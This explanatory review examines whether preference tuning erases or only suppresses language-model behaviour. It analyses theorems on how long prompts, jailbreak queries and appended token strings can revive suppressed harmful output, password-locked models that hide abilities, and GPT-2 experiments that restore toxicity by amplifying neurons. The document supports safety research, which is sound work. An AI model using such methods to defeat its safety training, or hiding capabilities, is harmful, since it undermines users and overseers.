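# Does preference fine-tuning remove a behaviour from a language model or only suppress it, and can long prompts bring it back?

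## What it means for tuning to remove a behaviour

A large language model is a program that has learned to predict how a text continues by training on a vast body of text. That text includes abuse, falsehoods and instructions for doing harm, and the model learns to continue those as well. Developers therefore train it further, on people's judgements of which responses are better, until it rarely produces what people disapprove of. Researchers disagree about whether this further training erases the unwanted behaviour or only makes it unlikely, in which case the right prompt, perhaps a very long one, could bring it back. The answer affects how much developers can infer from a model's good behaviour in tests, which cover only a small fraction of the prompts that users will write.

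### Language models and how developers tune them

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens it gives a probability to each candidate for the next one. Multiplying these along a text yields the probability of the whole:

P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

where the upright bar means "given". A model is thus a probability distribution over texts. To generate a response, software draws a token, appends it, and draws the next from the new probabilities. A prompt is a beginning that the user has fixed. It leaves the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) as they were and narrows the distribution to texts that open in that way, which probability theory calls conditioning. What is rare among all texts can be common among those with a particular opening: few texts are limericks, but most that start "There was an old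 man from Peru" are.

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to make text from a huge corpus, mostly from the web, more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text and is not trained to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how a base model and a tuned model respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, gives the right name and then continues with governors, senators and fragments of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model from the Allen Institute for AI, answers in two sentences and stops.

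Two kinds of tuning account for most of that difference. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same next-token training on a much smaller set of chosen responses, which the model learns to imitate. Preference tuning raises the probability of responses that people prefer. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a reward model learns to score responses as those people would, and the language model is trained to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the compared pairs. The datasets can be small. For its 2022 model InstructGPT, OpenAI used about 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

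A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and unrestrained training against it ruins the language model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a model would score highest by putting all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty from the reward, which grows as the tuned model's distribution moves away from the original model's. A larger penalty strength, k, keeps the model closer to its starting point but limits how much reward it can gain. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used this penalty in 2026.

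This kind of tuning seems to select among things the base model could already do more than it teaches new ones. Lambert calls this the elicitation view. He expects it to hold for light tuning but not for frontier models, where developers now use far more computation after pretraining than they once did.

### Odds, evidence and KL divergence

Arguments about long prompts often rely on Bayes' rule for two hypotheses. Under this rule, the odds after a piece of evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the evidence's probabilities under the two hypotheses. For example, a transcript of online replies might come from either a forum, where 90% of replies are rude, or a help desk, where 30% are. Before anyone reads it, the odds that it came from the forum are 1 to 1,000. A rude reply is three times as probable on the forum, so each one triples the odds, provided that the replies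 are independent of one another. Six rude replies in a row bring the odds to 729 to 1,000. A seventh brings them to 2,187 to 1,000, which is a 69% probability that the transcript came from the forum.

The calculation is easier in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), because on that scale we can add up the pieces of evidence. The reader starts at −6.9 and each rude reply adds 1.1, so seven of them bring the total to +0.8, which is above even odds. Repetition quickly overcomes small starting odds. Even at 1 to a million, a thousand times lower, the reader needs only 13 rude replies. But if the starting odds are exactly zero, no number of rude replies can raise them, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero.

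A real forum transcript would contain the odd polite reply, and each of those divides the odds by seven (0.1 against 0.7). Over replies that do come from the forum, the average change in log-odds is 0.9 × 1.10 − 0.1 × 1.95, or 0.79 per reply. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the forum's distribution from the help desk's. In general

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) ),

summed over everything that could occur and measured, with natural logarithms, in nats. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. It is not quite a distance, because the direction matters: from the help desk's side the figure is 1.03. At 0.79 nats per reply, a typical forum transcript passes even odds after about nine replies.

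Prompting can be seen as a Bayesian update in which the prompt is the evidence and the hypotheses are about what kind of text is under way. Korbak and colleagues show that preference tuning with a KL penalty also amounts to a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. How closely a real model's response to a prompt matches that of an ideal Bayesian reader is a separate, empirical question.

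### Three meanings of "removed"

A developer who reports that tuning removed a behaviour could mean that the behaviour no longer appears on ordinary prompts, that no prompt brings it out, or that nothing in the weights would make it quick to relearn.

An invented example shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false. A company has a base model that insults people in 5% of its replies to homework questions. After preference tuning, testers send it 10,000 ordinary questions and get no insults. One tester then pastes in a transcript of sixty exchanges, each with a tutor insulting a pupil, followed by a new question, and the model replies with an insult. A customer later fine-tunes the same model on thirty rude replies, and the rate of insults returns to 5%. A comparison model, whose pretraining text contained no insults, needs three thousand rude replies to reach that rate.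 The company's tuning removed the insults only from ordinary use.

Even if a model produces no insults in 10,000 replies, its true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at the usual 95% confidence. That rate is a log-odds of about −8, and tripling the odds eight times would make an insult more likely than not. We therefore can't distinguish a small probability from zero by sampling replies to ordinary prompts, and that difference matters most when the prompt is long.

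Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, fine-tuned models to perform well on tasks such as coding and mathematics only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. On tasks that called for a long written answer, further fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Because the researchers hid these abilities on purpose, the experiment shows that fine-tuning can hide an ability without removing it, but not how often ordinary preference tuning does so.

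Greenblatt and colleagues also distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it performs well on representative inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt gets it to perform well. A reasonable prompt can't supply the capability itself, as a French–English dictionary would in a test of translation. The claim that no prompt brings out a behaviour needs the same restriction, because getting a model to copy an insult from its prompt doesn't show whether tuning had removed the behaviour.

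Even with the proviso, the claim is hard to prove because nobody can try every prompt. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, mention a method of unlearning (training meant to delete chosen knowledge) that resisted many automated attacks but failed against attacks written by people. They instead tested whether the information remained in the weights. They count a fact as removed only if the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different had the fact been different, for example if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. They took sets of facts that a model had supposedly unlearned, retrained the model on four fifths of each set, and asked about the remaining fifth, which nobody could guess from the rest. For every method they tried that left the model otherwise usable, accuracy on facts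 from pretraining recovered to at least 88% of its level before unlearning. Retraining could hardly have taught the model the held-out facts, so the weights must still have contained them.

Unlike a date, rudeness is something any competent model can pick up from examples, so relearning it quickly means little without a comparison. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They pretrained one small model on equal amounts of English and Korean and another on the English alone, then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages until the KL divergence between them was close to zero. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had lost its Korean. But when the researchers then trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it far faster than the one that had never seen any. The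 models had only 100 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and a language is not a disposition. Still, the result shows that a model's weights can retain something that no test of its outputs on that text would detect.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, describes 6.9-billion-parameter models that might pass the test on the weights. Their developers had built safety into pretraining, and the models resisted 10,000 steps of malicious fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related data. Methods applied after pretraining have a poorer record. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) sorts them on a similar scale, from behavioural suppression through weakened internal representations to true forgetting, where the model is equivalent to one that never saw the data. None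 of the families of methods it reviews achieves true forgetting. Unlike those methods, preference tuning mostly does not aim at deletion, so it would be surprising if it met the strictest standard by accident.

Tuning methods that fall short of that standard can still differ widely. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, started from a model organism, a model that researchers deliberately train to show a fault. Theirs gave harmful replies 29.5% of the time on a set of open-ended questions. SFT reduced the rate to 3.83% and a form of reinforcement learning reduced it to 3.15%, so the two methods looked similarly effective. After further training on 18,000 examples of the data that had caused the fault, the rate was 14.82% for the SFT model and 6.28% for the reinforcement learning model. The return of a suppressed behaviour under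 further training is called reactivation, and a low rate beforehand is a poor predictor of how much reactivation will occur.

### Three views of what tuning does

On the mixture view, a tuned model's distribution is a weighted sum of component distributions, and the old behaviour is still one of them, with a small weight. Text in the prompt that is typical of that component raises its weight. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt makes the model behave like that component.

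According to the bypass view, tuning leaves in place the mechanism that produced the behaviour and adds a small change that bypasses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls this change a "wrapper", a term it takes from work by Jain and colleagues. Anything that defeats the wrapper, such as a prompt or a little further training, reactivates the original mechanism.

The durable-removal view holds that old behaviour survives because of weaknesses in particular training methods, not in training itself. He et al. support this view with a method that trains a model to recover from the middle of a bad response as well as to begin a good one. In most of their settings, this method held up better under later training than the standard methods did.

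These views can overlap, since a bypass might be what keeps the old component's share small. They part on the following points:

- Whether the KL penalty, by tying the tuned model to its starting point, guarantees that some of the old behaviour survives for a long prompt to amplify.
- Whether a tuned model slides back without a push. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that models tend to keep their pretrained distribution, and that deeper alignment makes for a faster return when someone does push; a durable method would have to overcome both tendencies.
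- Whether the tuned model's behaviour converges on the base model's as prompts lengthen, or levels off short of it.
- Whether tuning lowers only the starting odds, which a longer prompt can make up, or also changes how much each example in the prompt counts as evidence.
- Whether a long prompt that brings the behaviour out has recalled something the model kept, or has taught it afresh, as the dictionary would.

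## The view that the old behaviour survives as part of a mixture

Of the three views, the mixture view has the most exact argument behind it. Wolf and colleagues use a framework they call Behavior Expectation Bounds to derive how many sentences of prompt are enough to make a well-behaved model behave badly. Using their own estimates of the quantities involved, they find that a handful is enough. This number hardly depends on how rare the bad behaviour was to begin with, but it does depend on several assumptions about the model that are hard to check.

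### Scores and components

The framework starts with a score. For a given behaviour, such as politeness, a function B assigns each sentence a number from −1 (very rude) to +1 (very polite). Wolf and colleagues take it for granted that every sentence has a true score. A model's behaviour is then the average score of the sentences it produces:

B_P = Σ P(s) · B(s)

The model's behaviour after a prompt is the same average with P(s | prompt) in place of P(s). If 99 of every 100 sentences score +1 and the other scores −1, the model's behaviour is 0.98.

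Next comes a split of the model's distribution over texts:

P = w·Q + (1 − w)·R

Here Q is the badly behaved component, R is everything else, and w is Q's share before any prompt. The idea comes from pretraining. A corpus mixes sources with different habits, such as Reddit, Wikipedia and code repositories, and a model that imitated the corpus perfectly would reproduce that mixture. The rude sources make up Q and the others make up R. Because averages are linear, the unprompted model's average score is w·B_Q + (1 − w)·B_R, where B_Q and B_R are the average scores of Q and R. If R is polite and w is tiny, the model is polite on average, however rude Q is.

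The split applies to whole texts, not single sentences. It is as if either Q or R were picked at random before the first word and then used to produce the entire text. Someone who sees only the opening can work out which was probably picked, as the reader of the forum transcript could.

Q has to meet two conditions. First, after every possible prompt, its average score must be no higher than some negative number γ. Second, it must be distinguishable from R. For every n, the KL divergence D(Q‖R) between their predictions for the next sentence, averaged over passages of n sentences drawn from Q, must exceed d. Each further sentence drawn from Q therefore supplies more than d nats of evidence for Q over R on average, even after the first thousand.

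Wolf and colleagues call a model γ-prompt-misalignable if, for every margin ε above zero, some prompt brings its average score below γ + ε.

### How a prompt shifts the weights

The probability that a model continues a prompt s with a sentence t is P(s followed by t) divided by P(s). Substituting the mixture into both gives

P(t | s) = [ w·Q(s)·Q(t | s) + (1 − w)·R(s)·R(t | s) ] / [ w·Q(s) + (1 − w)·R(s) ].

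This is again a mixture of Q and R, but Q now has the weight

w(s) = w·Q(s) / [ w·Q(s) + (1 − w)·R(s) ].

In log-odds the change is a simple addition:

log[ w(s) / (1 − w(s)) ] = log[ w / (1 − w) ] + log[ Q(s) / R(s) ].

This is Bayes' rule with the prompt as the evidence. A prompt that is much more probable under Q than under R raises Q's share, which under this formula can get arbitrarily close to 1.

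The log-ratio for a passage of n sentences measures the evidence it carries, and is the sum of the log-ratios for its sentences, each conditioned on the sentences before it. In a passage drawn from Q, each sentence contributes more than d on average, so the passage contributes more than n·d on average. At least one passage must have a log-ratio at least as high as this average, and that passage is used as the prompt.

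It remains to turn weights into scores. After the prompt, the model's average score differs from Q's by 1 − w(s) times the gap between R's score and Q's, and that gap is at most 2. Keeping 1 − w(s) below ε/2 would therefore do. Wolf and colleagues allow themselves another factor of two, and arrive at their Theorem 1. Under the conditions above, some prompt of

(1/d) · ( log 1/w + log 1/ε + log 4 )

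sentences brings the model's average score below γ + ε.

If w = e⁻²⁰, which is about one in 485 million, and ε = 0.1, the three logarithms are 20, 2.3 and 1.4, which add up to 23.7. If d is 5, dividing gives 4.7, so 5 sentences are enough. If d is 20, 2 sentences are enough. All these values lie within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated from Llama models. If each sentence supplies exactly 5 nats, Q's weight grows as follows.

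| Sentences in the prompt | Log-odds of Q | Weight of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | 0.000000002 |
| 1 | −15 | 0.0000003 |
| 2 | −10 | 0.00005 |
| 3 | −5 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | +5 | 0.993 |

Almost all of the visible change happens between the third and fifth sentences. A tester who stopped after three sentences would see Q account for less than 1% of the output, and might reasonably conclude that the model was robust.

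The formula also shows that making a rare behaviour rarer adds little to the length of the prompt needed to bring it back. Cutting w by a factor of a thousand adds log 1,000, or 6.9, to the sum in brackets, which lengthens the prompt by 6.9/d sentences. That is 1.4 sentences if d is 5, and about a third of a sentence if d is 20. Doubling the length of the prompt in the example by lowering w alone would mean cutting w from one in 485 million to about one in ten billion billion. Halving d would have the same effect. The strongest point in favour of the mixture view is that tuning can greatly improve a model's record on ordinary prompts while adding only a sentence or two to the prompt that brings the old behaviour back.

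A prompt that exists may still be hard to find, so Wolf and colleagues prove a second version, Theorem 5, about prompts drawn at random from Q. It also assumes that the variance of the evidence grows by less than σ² per sentence. Most passages from Q then work if they are longer than both twice the length in Theorem 1 and 4σ²/(d²δ) sentences, where δ is the chance of failure the attacker will accept. With the numbers above, d = 5 and δ = 0.1, the minimum length is 10 sentences if σ is a third of d and about 40 if σ equals d.

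### Protective openings and choosing among answers

Developers often place instructions to behave well at the start of every conversation. In this framework such an opening is a passage from R, so its sentences are evidence for R, and an attacker has to cancel them. Let d′ be an upper limit on how much evidence for R an average sentence of R's text supplies. Theorem 2 covers an opening of m sentences. With probability 1 − δ, a prompt of the following length is enough:

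(1/d) · ( log 1/w + log 1/ε + log 4 ) + (d′/d)·m + (σ/d)·√(m/δ) + 1

Wolf and colleagues published the formula in this form in 2024. Their preprint has log 1/δ instead of log 1/ε, which looks like a slip, since the proof leads to ε. The theorem assumes more than Theorem 1 does. Q must remain distinguishable from R after any text that ends in a bad sentence, and R must always give a bad sentence a lower probability than Q does. The extra 1 at the end of the formula counts a bad sentence that the attacker writes first to meet the distinguishability condition.

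With d = 5, d′ = 10, σ = 2.5 and δ = 0.1, an opening of ten sentences raises the length sufficient for an attack from 5 sentences to 31. This length grows in proportion to the length of the opening, but only with the logarithm of 1/w, so by this measure ten sentences of instructions protect a model far better than a thousandfold cut in w. Shorter attacks may still succeed. In an experiment on Llama 2, an opening prompt delayed the change by only about one sentence. A model's own polite replies also count as evidence for R, so an attacker who works over several turns has to write more in total (Theorem 3).

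Another defence is to sample n answers to each prompt and show the user only the highest-scoring one. The user then sees a bad answer only if all n are bad, which happens with probability w(s)ⁿ if each answer comes from Q with probability w(s). In the example with d = 5, Q's weight after five sentences is 0.993, so there is a 49% chance that at least one of 100 answers comes from R. After six sentences the chance is 0.5%. Theorem 4 shows that, in general, the sufficient length grows by (log n)/d. Choosing the best of a thousand answers therefore protects exactly as well as cutting w by a factor of a thousand, but requires a thousand times the computation on every request.

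Theorem 4 covers only systems that always show one of the answers, so it does not apply to a system that can withhold all of them, for example when a separate filter scores every one as bad.

### Whether real models meet the conditions

In their abstract, Wolf and colleagues say that, within the limits of their framework, the result covers every behaviour the model gives a finite probability. Those limits matter because a positive probability alone is not enough for the result to apply.

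Suppressed rudeness can't always be brought back by a prompt. If a model ignores its prompt and makes each sentence rude with a probability of 1%, whatever came before, then rudeness has a positive probability that no prompt can raise. Theorem 1 doesn't apply to this model because it has no component that is always rude. If it had such a component, Q, with weight w, Q would produce n rude sentences in a row with certainty, so the whole model would do so with a probability of at least w. But the model's actual probability is 0.01ⁿ, which falls below any positive number once n is large enough, so w must be zero. In general, an always-rude component can have no more weight than the probability that the unprompted model starts out rude and never stops, so a positive weight requires much more than an occasional rude sentence.

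Later writers sometimes omit the theorem's premise that the model has a lasting bad component. *Emergence World* (2026), which presents a platform for studying groups of AI agents over long periods, cites the theorem as proof that prompts of bounded length can elicit any behaviour with positive probability in the base model. This also refers to the wrong model, because the w in the theorem belongs to whichever model receives the prompt. If tuning had reduced w to zero, the behaviour's frequency in the base model would not matter.

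#### A weight above zero

The theorem assumes in its definitions that w is positive, and the proof doesn't establish this. In their Appendix A, Wolf and colleagues reply that any language model can be written as a sum of components if one introduces hidden variables, such as the source of each training text. This is a fair approximation for a base model but much less secure for a tuned one, because preference tuning doesn't train a model to reproduce a corpus in which rude sources have a fixed share. Wolf and colleagues write more accurately in their conference slides that the model's distribution "is assumed to be" such a mixture. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) still rely on this assumption in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*. They use the same log-odds formula for models that read images as well as text, and assume that the harmful component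 keeps a positive weight after safety training.

Some indirect evidence supports the split. Wolf and colleagues took statements that express the desired or the undesired side of 100 different behaviours, and recorded the internal activations of LLaMA models as they processed each statement. A simple classifier distinguished the two sides from these activations with an average accuracy of about 95%, so the models represent the difference. But any model that understood the statements would represent it, including the imaginary one that is rude at random 1% of the time, if that model processed its prompt before ignoring it. Wolf and colleagues also split the model's probabilities for the next token into a part due to the "bad" activations and a remainder. A split at each token is weaker than the theorem requires, since the 1% model can also be split, sentence by sentence, into a rude part and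 a polite one.

#### A context of limited length

Real models accept prompts only up to some maximum length, called the context window. Wolf and colleagues note in a footnote that texts of the window's length can replace texts of any length in their notation. With this replacement, w is positive for any Q, because a language model's final step gives every token a positive probability, and so every text that fits in the window has a positive probability too.

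The always-rude component's weight may be far too small to matter. If the 1% model has a window of 100 sentences, that weight is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or about e⁻⁴⁶⁰, and each rude sentence supplies 4.6 nats of evidence for the component. At ε = 0.1, Theorem 1 requires a prompt of about 101 sentences, one more than fits in the window, so the theorem is true of this model but has no consequences for it.

With a finite window, comparing log 1/w with the total evidence that fits in the window is more useful than asking whether w is exactly zero. Wolf and colleagues observe that limits on prompt length could serve as a guardrail "in theory". Long windows make that guardrail weak unless the evidence per sentence is tiny. A window of a million tokens holds about 40,000 sentences of 25 tokens each. Even at 0.001 nats per sentence, they can supply 40 nats of evidence, twice the 20 nats needed to offset a starting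 weight of e⁻²⁰.

#### A component that stays bad

Q must score at or below γ after every prompt, including prompts that ask it to stop or in which a moderator has just reprimanded everyone. Text from a real forum would probably fail that test, because forum users sometimes apologise. The proof uses the condition only for the prompt that it constructs, so it would be enough for Q to stay bad after the run of bad text in that prompt. Even this weaker condition excludes models that tend to stop behaving badly soon after they start.

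A model might write in either a polite or a rude voice, with a 10% chance of returning to the polite voice after each rude sentence. The chance that it stays rude for n further sentences is 0.9ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so no component that is rude for ever has a positive weight. The theorem's premise therefore fails. Most of its conclusion still holds, because a prompt that ends in the rude voice makes the next sentence rude 90% of the time, but a longer prompt cannot raise that chance. If the chance of returning were 95%, the same prompt would produce a rude sentence only 5% of the time. The method of He and colleagues, which trains a model to recover from the middle of a bad response, can be understood as an attempt to raise the chance of returning to politeness.

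The score applies to single sentences, and Wolf and colleagues acknowledge in Appendix A that they guarantee only a bad next sentence. A model that writes one harmful sentence, breaks off and apologises counts as misaligned. They suggest scoring paragraphs instead, which would change the values of w and d but leave the argument intact. The change could be large for a model that often recovers, because a paragraph that is bad throughout might be far rarer than a bad sentence.

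#### Evidence that doesn't fade

The derivation multiplies d by n, so it assumes that each sentence adds the same amount of evidence however many came before. This may not hold, because R is everything in the model other than Q, including the general ability to continue a pattern. After twenty rude sentences, R may also predict a rude one, and then the twenty-first hardly favours Q over R. The output would still be rude, but because R was continuing the pattern in the prompt and not because Q had returned.

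Wolf and colleagues show that a long enough prompt can still bring the behaviour back if the evidence from the n-th sentence shrinks in proportion to 1/nᵃ, with a below 1, because the total still grows without limit. In the example with w = e⁻²⁰ and d = 5, if the n-th sentence supplies 5/√n nats, ten sentences supply about as much evidence as five did at the constant rate. If it supplies 5/n² nats instead, the total never exceeds about 8.2, however long the prompt. The log-odds then never rise above about −11.8, which is a weight of about 1 in 130,000. Such a model would be safe from this attack even though w was positive and its first rude sentence supplied 5 nats of evidence.

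In Appendix A, Wolf and colleagues accept that they need the two components to keep a finite distance from each other. They point to two models with opposite behaviours, the ordinary tuned model and one they had fine-tuned to behave badly, which kept such a distance over the lengths they measured. It is harder to establish whether the parts of a single model would also do so, because nobody can separate the parts to compare them.

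#### Many ways to split one distribution

It may not be clear which parts to compare. Suppose a model insults the user in 5% of single replies. We can describe it as a mixture of a component that always insults, with a weight of 0.05, and a remainder that never does. We can also use a component that insults half the time, with a weight of 0.1, and the same remainder. Or we can give the component that always insults a weight of 0.02 and let the remainder insult in 3.1% of replies. All three mixtures give the same model. In general, if P is the model's distribution, any distribution Q can serve as a component with any weight up to the smallest value of P(x)/Q(x) over all texts x.

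The theorem still holds, because it applies to every split that meets its conditions. An attacker needs only one such split, and can choose the one that gives the shortest prompt. But the idea that a model has *the* bad component, with a measurable weight, is harder to defend, because any estimate of w depends on a choice of Q. Wolf and colleagues concede that there is no natural way to extract components from a model, and use models fine-tuned on particular behaviours as stand-ins.

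For the same reason, we can't infer from the split how a network works inside. P can be a mixture of Q and R even if no group of weights corresponds to either. Failing to find a separate rude mechanism in the network wouldn't refute the mixture view, and eliciting rudeness with a long prompt wouldn't prove that such a mechanism exists.

An attacker may not need access to Q, although the proof draws its prompt from it. In Appendix A, Wolf and colleagues point out that the formula for the weights requires only that the prompt be more probable under Q than under R by a factor much larger than (1 − w)/w. Text from any source that resembles Q might meet this condition, and in their experiments text from the fine-tuned stand-ins did change the tuned model's behaviour. They add that the theorem gives an upper bound on the length needed, so shorter prompts could also work.

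### An impossibility argument without a lasting component

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) reach a similar conclusion from different assumptions. They describe the earlier result as assuming that the output splits into a good and a bad component. They don't make that assumption, and their argument doesn't depend on the length of the prompt.

They divide each prompt into a concept, the information requested, and a query, the way of asking for it. "A tutorial on making a cake" is a concept, and "Tell me how to" is a query. They assume that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, and that the query affects only how probable each one is. For a harmful concept, some possible answers are harmful and others, such as refusals, are safe. An attacker keeps the concept and rewords the query. The attack succeeds if the total probability of the harmful answers reaches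 a small threshold p, because someone who can ask 1/p times can expect to receive one of them.

Su and colleagues' key assumption about tuning is that it leaves harmful answers possible. This resembles the premise that w is above zero, but it is weaker in one respect, because individual harmful answers must keep some probability but needn't belong to a component that stays bad through a long text. As support, they cite an experiment by Huang and colleagues, who obtained a variety of harmful answers from tuned models by changing only the settings used to pick tokens from the model's probabilities. Su and colleagues also attribute the survival of these answers to the KL penalty. Instead of distinguishability, they assume that an attacker can shift the model's distribution over answers by up to a distance r.

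The proof is geometric. If n answers are possible, the model's response to a prompt is a point in a space with n − 1 dimensions, where each point is one way of sharing out the probability among the answers. Part of this space is the safe zone, where harmful answers have a total probability below p. If the harmful answers are numerous, the safe zone is a minute part of the whole, and many of its points lie so close to the edge that an attacker can push the model over it. Su and colleagues prove that a jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets past the model's safety training, exists with a probability of at least

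1 − g · ( 1 − Φ(a + r·√(n − 1)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and a grows with the number of harmful answers. The probability is taken over the models that a training process might produce. The factor g measures how densely that process packs its models into the part of the safe zone beyond the attacker's reach, compared with scattering them evenly over the whole space.

Whether the lower bound is useful depends mainly on g. Suppose that 1,001 answers are possible, 501 of them are harmful, and p is 0.1. Then a is about 42, and a model placed at random has less than a 1 in 10²⁰⁰ chance of being safe. But developers don't place models at random. Suppose that training always puts at least 90% of the probability on one stock refusal. This confines the model to a copy of the space shrunk to a tenth of its width, and in 1,000 dimensions that copy has 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ times the original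 volume. If training spreads models evenly within the copy, g is 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Unless r is large, the lower bound is then a huge negative number and guarantees nothing.

Su and colleagues allow for this by excluding models concentrated in an extremely safe region. They consider such concentration unrealistic because the harmful answers in a pretraining corpus far outnumber any set of safe answers that people could write by hand. But a model needs only one safe answer, such as a stock refusal, if it gives that answer nearly every time, and the larger number of harmful answers doesn't show that training can't achieve this. The title of their theorem, "Jailbreak is unavoidable", therefore overstates their result, much as the abstract by Wolf and colleagues overstates its own.

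If the KL penalty keeps a tuned model close to a starting model that gives harmful answers, a safer reference should help. Su and colleagues tested this by modifying DPO so that, for harmful prompts only, the reference was the starting model's response to the same prompt with an added request to follow ethical standards. They ran eleven kinds of test, from direct requests to automated attacks, on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. On average, the tests drew harmful answers 44% of the time from the starting model, 42% after ordinary DPO and 37% after the modified version. On 100 requests from another collection, AdvBench, the averages were 40%, 28% and 21%. On a test of general helpfulness, the starting model scored 6.3, the ordinary DPO model 6.8 and the modified model 6.6.

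The AdvBench results also show that a model's responses to plain requests tell us little about the rest of its distribution. Neither DPO model complied with any of the 100 requests when they were presented plainly. When an automated search appended a string of tokens to each request, the ordinary DPO model complied with 47% and the modified one with 38%.

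## The view that the old machinery survives behind a bypass

The bypass view concerns the internal mechanism by which a network produces its text, which the mixture view leaves open. It took its present form in a study of one small model, GPT-2. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) located the parts of the model that promote toxic words, used DPO to make the model much less toxic, and found those parts almost unchanged.

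### Toxic vectors in GPT-2

GPT-2 medium has 24 layers. For each token, the network maintains a list of 1,024 numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. The final version determines the probabilities for the next token. Part of each layer, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, consists of 4,096 neurons, and each neuron has two vectors of weights, a key u and a value v. If x is the residual stream, the MLP adds

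Σ aᵢ·vᵢ, where aᵢ = σ(x·uᵢ).

The function σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative numbers into values close to zero. A neuron's key therefore determines when the neuron is active, and its value determines which tokens the neuron makes more likely.

Lee and colleagues looked for the neurons that promote toxicity by training a probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell toxic from non-toxic online comments using the last layer's residual stream. The probe classified 94% of the validation comments correctly. The researchers then picked the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe's weights. The tokens these vectors promote most include swear words, insults and sexual terms. Subtracting one of the vectors from the residual stream while the model wrote reduced its average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305, which suggests that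 the vectors affect what the model writes.

The researchers then tuned the model with DPO on pairs of continuations, one toxic and one not. After about 6,000 pairs, the toxicity score was 0.208.

### The offset

Fine-tuning hardly changed the weights. Each set of weights, including the toxic vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, where 1 means an identical direction. But the toxic vectors were much less active, because small changes in earlier layers added up to a consistent shift in the residual stream, which Lee and colleagues call an offset. The shifted stream matched the toxic keys less well. Much of the offset came from nearly inactive neurons. Their activations were slightly below zero, so changing a value vector in one direction moved the stream a little in the opposite direction. The model has tens of thousands of these neurons.

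The researchers restored the toxicity by multiplying the keys of seven toxic neurons by ten. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, just above the original model's, while the model predicted ordinary text as well as before.

This shows that the toxic vectors still work, but it is weaker evidence that DPO steered around them. In Lee and colleagues' formula, which omits bias terms, multiplying a key by ten can't change the sign of x·u, so the scaling makes a toxic vector about ten times as active within the same region of the residual stream. Lee and colleagues instead describe the scaling as enlarging the region where the vector is active. This amplification could outweigh the effect of DPO without undoing it. Scaling the same seven keys in the original GPT-2 would show how much toxicity the amplification adds by itself.

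### How much the toxic neurons explain

The later paper *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which Lee co-wrote, disputes the mechanism. Yang, Sondej and colleagues set the activations of toxic neurons in four untuned models to the average values those neurons had after DPO. If DPO works by quietening these neurons, this change alone should reduce toxicity about as much as DPO does. The table gives the toxicity scores, which were measured with a different tool from the one used in the earlier study.

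| Model | Untuned | After DPO | Untuned, 256 toxic neurons changed | Untuned, about half of all neurons changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and about 3% in Llama. The rest comes from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons push the residual stream less towards toxicity than before, and the others push it more, so the improvement is the difference between two large, opposing totals. Yang and colleagues sort the helpful neurons into four groups by whether a neuron's value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation is positive or negative. The last column shows the effect of giving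 all four groups their tuned activations. Two of the scores are lower than those after DPO, which isn't surprising because the researchers chose only neurons that had moved in the helpful direction.

In GPT-2, amplifying seven neurons was enough to restore all the toxicity, even though quietening 256 neurons reproduces less than a quarter of DPO's effect. The two studies are compatible on this point, though they may look contradictory, because a behaviour can return through a different mechanism from the one that suppressed it.

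Yang and colleagues still conclude that the harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked". In another experiment that supports this, they changed the activations of 55% of Llama's neurons by 1% each, in the direction that reduces toxicity, without changing any weights. The toxicity score fell to 0.241, the same score as after DPO, with some loss on a measure of text quality. Reducing toxicity as much as DPO does therefore doesn't require removing anything.

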